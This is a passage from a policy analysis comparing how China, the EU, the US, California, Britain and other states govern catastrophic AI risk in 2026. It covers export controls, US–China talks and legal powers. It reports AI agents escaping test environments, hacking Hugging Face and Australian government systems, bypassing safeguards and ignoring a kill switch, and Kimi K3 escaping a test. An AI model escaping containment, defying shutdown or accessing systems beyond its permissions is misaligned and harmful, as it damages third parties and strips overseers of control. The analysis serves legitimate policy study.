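### Safety or industrial advantage

The commerce ministry says its aim is safety. The proposed ban on exporting AI that generates malicious code fits this aim, and so do the licences for vulnerability tools.

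Most of the draft fits better with protecting Chinese technology than with preventing danger from AI. It covers chip design and computing clusters, and it applies the same kind of control to solar cells, which pose no comparable danger. It would also control tools that detect AI-generated media, even though such tools can help prevent fraud. A model could need a licence because it ranks among the world's ten safest. A dangerous model that met none of the conditions could be exported freely, and a foreign criminal could still use a controlled model online.

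State media are open about the industrial aim. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Chinese analysts say the update is necessary to protect national security and stop core technologies from leaving the country. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) calls it routine management of technology trade that is not directed at any particular country. Xi linked the industrial and security aims in a 2020 speech, quoted by ChinaTalk, in which he said that protecting intellectual property bears on national security.

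Safety was therefore probably a real but secondary motive. The controls could still become useful for safety, because officials will learn which companies are sending powerful models abroad and could later make licences depend on tests for dangerous capabilities. As far as is known, the current draft does not require such tests.

### Speed, openness and follow-through

| Episode | Counted from | First public official warning | First new policy or draft rule | Known penalties |
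|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 5 February, the first warning | Same day | 85–115 days | None |
| American hacking models | April, the Mythos announcement | About 150 days | None specific to them | None |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July, its release | None that names K3 | 92 days, a draft that covers new models of its size | None |
| AI exports | 7 July, the report of official meetings | 101 days | 101 days, with registration at once | None |

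These intervals are rough. The one for OpenClaw starts late because there is no exact date when OpenClaw began to spread. The rule that would cover models as large as K3 was probably not a response to K3, since officials were discussing export limits before its release.

The strongest response, compulsory registration, came in the episode where China's technology was at stake. The commerce ministry could act at once partly because trade law already let it control what companies export. Even so, ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that had imposed registration while still in draft. No ministry had an equally clear power to delay an open-weight model because of what the model could help someone do. Zhou Hui's proposed "safety valve" would give the State Council such a power.

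Officials were most open about OpenClaw, whose flaws they described to millions of people. Chen openly named the American models he considered dangerous. Officials gave K3 no such attention, even though it was a Chinese product and foreign testers had found the problem. This suggests that officials talk more freely about dangers that do not embarrass a leading Chinese company, though they may instead have dealt with Moonshot in private.

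The authorities did not publicly punish anyone for creating a danger in any of these episodes. They did intervene over the ownership of an AI company. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese agent company that had moved to Singapore, and the deal was reversed after a security review led by the NDRC. The state was willing to undo a signed agreement to keep AI technology out of foreign hands, but it has not yet intervened as forcefully over a model's dangerous capabilities.

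The four cases show that Chinese agencies can notice a new AI danger, warn the public and start writing rules within months. They are weak evidence of how often this would happen. Even if officials had responded well in all four, and the four were a random sample, a state that responds well only half the time would have a 1 in 16 chance (0.5⁴) of the same result. The sample is also biased, because the cases became known when someone noticed them. It therefore leaves out dangers that everyone missed and problems that officials quietly solved. None of the cases caused mass harm, so they don't show how the state would cope once a catastrophe had begun.

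### Talks with Washington

An AI agent can cross a border before the governments on either side work out what has happened. Chinese and American officials had held no direct talks on AI safety for two years when Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). Teams from both countries first discussed AI about four months later, during trade talks led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (21 September 2026).

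After Xi's visit to Washington later that week, both governments announced that they would meet again in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two sides, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI".

The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines AI agents breaking into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure on their own, as OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government data portal. Neither government currently has a clear way to assure the other that such an intrusion is not a deliberate attack.

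By 10 November, more than six weeks after the agreement, the two countries were still establishing the channel, according to Bessent's remarks in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release. The two governments scheduled the next round of talks for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網. The dialogue had begun, but there is no public evidence that either side has used the channel.

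Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese account, in which Xi spoke only in general terms about preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. A verbal understanding that the two sides describe differently would be hard to enforce.

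The governments have not publicly defined an "incident", which could mean a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, or said who will answer the call. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, proposes settling which events each side must report, how quickly, what information it must share and what happens if it fails to comply. In May, Sheehan doubted that the two countries would call each other as soon as something went wrong. He preferred technical talks about testing, although he acknowledged that learning to test for a dangerous ability can also help a country build it.

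If a Chinese company or local government hid an escaped agent from the leadership, Beijing could not send a warning through even a perfectly designed channel. Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin on 24 November that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Agreed tests before release would give both governments a chance to find a dangerous model before they needed to use the channel.

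## Comparison with other countries

China and the United States would find it easier to agree on pre-release testing of AI models if either government already required it at home. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions were turning some practices into law.

The table compares China with four other authorities on five questions, as of early December 2026. California represents the American states because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there.

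| | Binding duty on catastrophic risk? | Who tests models? | Are results published? | Penalties | Penalty used over catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | No specific duty | Developers and the CAC, mainly for content; state-linked institutes test some frontier risks | Rarely, and often without naming the model | Warnings, fines, suspension, removal | No known case |
| European Union | Yes, for the most capable general-purpose models | Developers and outside experts; the European Commission may also test | Seldom; developers report to the Commission | Fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million; limits on sale | No; requests for information only |
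| United States, federal | No | Developers, and a government centre if they agree | Some | None specific to AI; general consumer law | No; one investigation is open |
| California | Yes, to publish and follow a safety framework | Developers, and any outsiders they choose | Yes, in summary | Up to $1 million per violation | No known case; a lawsuit under older laws is pending |
| United Kingdom | No | AI Security Institute, if developers agree | Partly | None specific to AI | No |

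### European powers and their use

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Act's code of practice lists weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

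The Commission can now also evaluate models and restrict their access to the European market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum under China's Cybersecurity Law.

So far the Commission has only asked questions. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, 22 days after its new powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from tests. The commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing, and that formal investigations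 could follow (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

The European Commission may lack authority over these incidents. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, unless the tests take place in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts therefore doubt the Act applies, while a Commission official argues that it can apply when a model escapes and affects the European market. China's generative AI measures have a similar gap for in-house models.

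The EU also relies heavily on what developers choose to tell it. An open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) points out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. Its signatories want the EU to independently check claims about computing power and test results.

European law could reach Chinese developers too. Training the largest Chinese model released by October 2026 took about twice the computing power set as the European threshold for systemic risk, and publishing a model's weights does not exempt it from the systemic risk rules. A Chinese company that offers such a model in Europe may therefore have to run safety tests that China does not require.

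### SB 53 and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The framework must cover models that a company uses only in-house. However, each company sets its own danger thresholds and may weaken them if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

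California's first AI safety law did not cover the most prominent incident of its first year. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state concluded that the attack did not meet the threshold for reporting. Most kinds of reportable incident involve death or injury, and the attack hurt nobody. The law can therefore leave a near-disaster unreported, even though a warning would be most useful at that point.

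OpenAI may also have broken the part of SB 53 that did apply to it. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the company had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Illinois has its own frontier AI measure, SB 315.

The US federal government prefers voluntary measures. President Trump signed an order in 2025 to block state AI safety laws, and in June 2026 he ordered the government to set up a voluntary system through which it would examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). On 29 September he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a one-page accord. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangers such as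 hacking and chemical weapons, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and assign independent board members to oversee the results.

Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord has no legal force, sets no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. The accord also does not specify what the auditors must test. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

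Like the pledges that Chinese companies made through their industry alliance in 2024, the accord doesn't specify when a company should stop. American consumer law could give the accord some indirect force, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a broken public promise as deception. The FTC is already investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

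### British tests without a law

Britain has no frontier AI law. Its AI Security Institute needs developers' permission to test unreleased models and cannot delay a release. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) reports that the institute has nevertheless evaluated more than 30 frontier systems. The institute also discovered that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment.

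Britain has experienced testers without legal powers, while the EU has legal powers but is still building up its ability to test. China's testing institutes also lack the authority to stop a release. Centralised states are not the only ones that separate testers from regulators.

### Broken promises and how they came to light

American developers have also fallen short of their commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and no law prevented it from doing so.

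OpenAI halted part of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, as Axios reported in August. It stopped training again after an agent bypassed several safeguards and did not respond to a "kill switch", according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. These pauses show that a company can stop work quickly without a government order, but OpenAI decided for itself what to halt and when to resume.

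Other failures took longer to emerge. In June 2026 OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The breach affected Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and came to light only after the attack on Hugging Face the following month. OpenAI says it learned of that attack from Hugging Face.

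Once the attack was public, people inside and outside the industry began to look for more problems. Anthropic searched over 140,000 of its own test runs and found three intrusions into other organisations' systems. Current and former OpenAI employees warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A bipartisan group of state attorneys general urged Congress to regulate large developers (California Attorney General, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*).

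On 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI announced the attack, California sued the company. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and misled the public about its safeguards. It states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident.

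OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It also pointed to its published technical reports and strengthened safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

Bonta is suing under unfair competition and public nuisance laws and wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted misled users instead. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than the money.

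California sued OpenAI even though the state had a lot to lose financially. Investment in its AI industry, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A Chinese city with a similar stake in a developer might well protect it. But California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is an elected Democrat in a state that often opposes Trump, so he could gain politically from confronting an industry that the president has left to regulate itself.

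The response has produced some new rules. California's governor ordered research into a kill switch for rogue agents and signed two bills on AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. But nearly all of the response came after agents had broken into other people's systems. If the first escaped agent had caused a catastrophe, the journalists, employees and prosecutors who responded would have acted too late.

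### Which of these channels exist in China

| Channel | How it worked in 2026 | Chinese counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | Hugging Face alerted OpenAI | Foreign victims can speak freely; Chinese ones might tell only the authorities |
| Companies | OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their agents' intrusions | Possible, but no Chinese developer is known to have done so |
| Press | News reports told Brussels of incidents it had missed | Journalists can expose some harms, but censors can stop them |
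| Employees | OpenAI staff warned the public | The law encourages reports to the authorities, not to the public |
| Regional governments | California sued OpenAI; Florida asked a court to restrict its frontier work | They cannot defy the leadership, though rival ministries can pass on warnings |
| Courts | A judge could order OpenAI to change its practices | Judges hear claims against companies but are not independent of the Party |
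| Elections | Concern about AI helped the Democrats win both chambers of Congress in November | None |
| Foreign testers | British testers found Kimi K3's escape | They can test open-weight models, but not those a company keeps to itself |

Most of the channels that remain in China lead to officials. That could be enough if officials act on what they hear, but outsiders have little power to make them act. Beijing would struggle to hide an intrusion into a foreign company's systems, but could more easily hide one that affected only a Chinese company.

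The American and Chinese records are hard to compare. No Chinese developer has publicly admitted to losing control of its agents 80 times. That could be because Chinese developers' agents are better contained or less capable than OpenAI's, because the developers haven't looked for escapes, or because they have reported them privately.

### Four other centralised states

If central power explains why China has no binding duty on catastrophic AI risk, other centralised states should tend to lack one too. Vietnam, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Russia appear to. None of the four is publicly known to have blocked a model or punished a developer over such a risk.

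Vietnam passed a general AI law in December 2025, which China has yet to do. The law took effect in March 2026 and sorts AI systems by the harm they could do in use. It mainly covers applications, such as those in healthcare or finance, rather than a model's ability to design a pathogen. Vietnam has no frontier developers, so a strict law would burden its industry less than a similar law would burden China's.

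The UAE has only a non-binding charter on AI, but G42, an Abu Dhabi company whose chairman is the country's national security adviser, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024. In early 2025 it published a frontier safety policy with thresholds for biological and cyber dangers, which no Chinese developer is known to have done. A centralised system therefore does not prevent a company from making detailed public commitments.

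G42 had strong commercial reasons to reassure foreigners. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, and G42 needs the US government's permission to buy advanced American chips. Chinese developers have less to gain from a safety policy, because the United States restricts their access to chips out of national rivalry, and a safety policy would not change that.

Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority has published ethical principles and guidelines on generative AI, but they are not binding. The country's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, which builds data centres and Arabic-language models. Like G42, Humain depends on American chips.

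Russian companies signed a voluntary code of AI ethics in 2021. A 2024 law requires companies to insure against the harm they might cause when they try out AI, for example in driverless vehicles, under exemptions from ordinary rules. Sanctions make it hard for Russian developers to buy advanced chips, and their models are well behind the frontier.

China takes a larger part in international work on AI safety than Russia or Vietnam. China, Saudi Arabia and the UAE signed the Bletchley Declaration and have nominees on the expert panel that advised Bengio and colleagues, while Russia and Vietnam did not sign and have no nominees.

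### Political system or place in the race

China differs from the other countries in more than its political system:

| | Political authority | Position of its developers | Access to advanced chips | Money for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Divided | Leading | Its companies design them | Very large |
| China | Centralised | Close behind | American export controls | Large |
| European Union | Divided | Further behind | Mostly free | Moderate |
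| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Centralised | Further behind | American licences | Large |
| Vietnam | Centralised | Far behind | Limited | Small |
| Russia | Centralised | Far behind | Sanctions | Small |

Each of these differences could affect safety on its own. A country far from the frontier has no dangerous model to regulate, so its lack of rules is weak evidence about its political system. A shortage of chips leaves less computing power for safety tests and encourages companies to publish their models' weights. Rich developers can afford large safety teams. Rivalry gives the Chinese and US governments a reason to avoid any rule that might slow their own companies, while the EU mostly regulates other countries' developers.

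Beliefs about the danger may also differ. CNA reports that American debate focuses on whether frontier AI could threaten humanity, whereas Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Those beliefs might depend on the political system, since censorship affects which warnings people hear.

Comparing China with the United States cannot show how much central power and America's lead in AI each affect safety practice. Suppose researchers score safety practice out of ten, and the United States gets six and China four. At least three explanations could produce these scores. Central power might lower China's score by two points while America's lead has no effect, or the lead might raise the American score by two points while central power has no effect. Central power might even raise China's score by one point while the lead raises the American score by three.

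Researchers would need a centralised state that leads in AI, or a democracy that is close behind and short of chips, to separate the effects of a country's political system from those of its position in AI and its access to chips. Neither exists, and studying more small countries would not help because they have no frontier developers.

South Korea, a democracy whose AI developers trail China's, offers a partial comparison. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places safety duties on developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. A country can therefore pass such a rule even when its developers are behind. But the threshold is so high that the rule may not yet apply to any Korean model.

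Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. High-income countries did better, but income did not fully explain the differences. Only six countries had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents, so this weakness extends well beyond China. The assessment covers publicly documented arrangements, and a country can have a reporting rule that nobody follows. The sample is also too small to separate five possible causes: political system, distance from the frontier, chips, wealth and rivalry. Even if each is a simple yes or no, they make 32 combinations (2⁵), more than the number of countries assessed.

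Changes within one country over time can help show the effect of other factors, because its political system stays roughly the same. Zhipu, Moonshot and ByteDance announced their new safety measures as Chinese models approached the frontier, which fits the idea that a company's place in the race affects how it handles safety. But the measures also followed Xi's speech on loss of control and the attack on Hugging Face, either of which could have prompted the companies to act.
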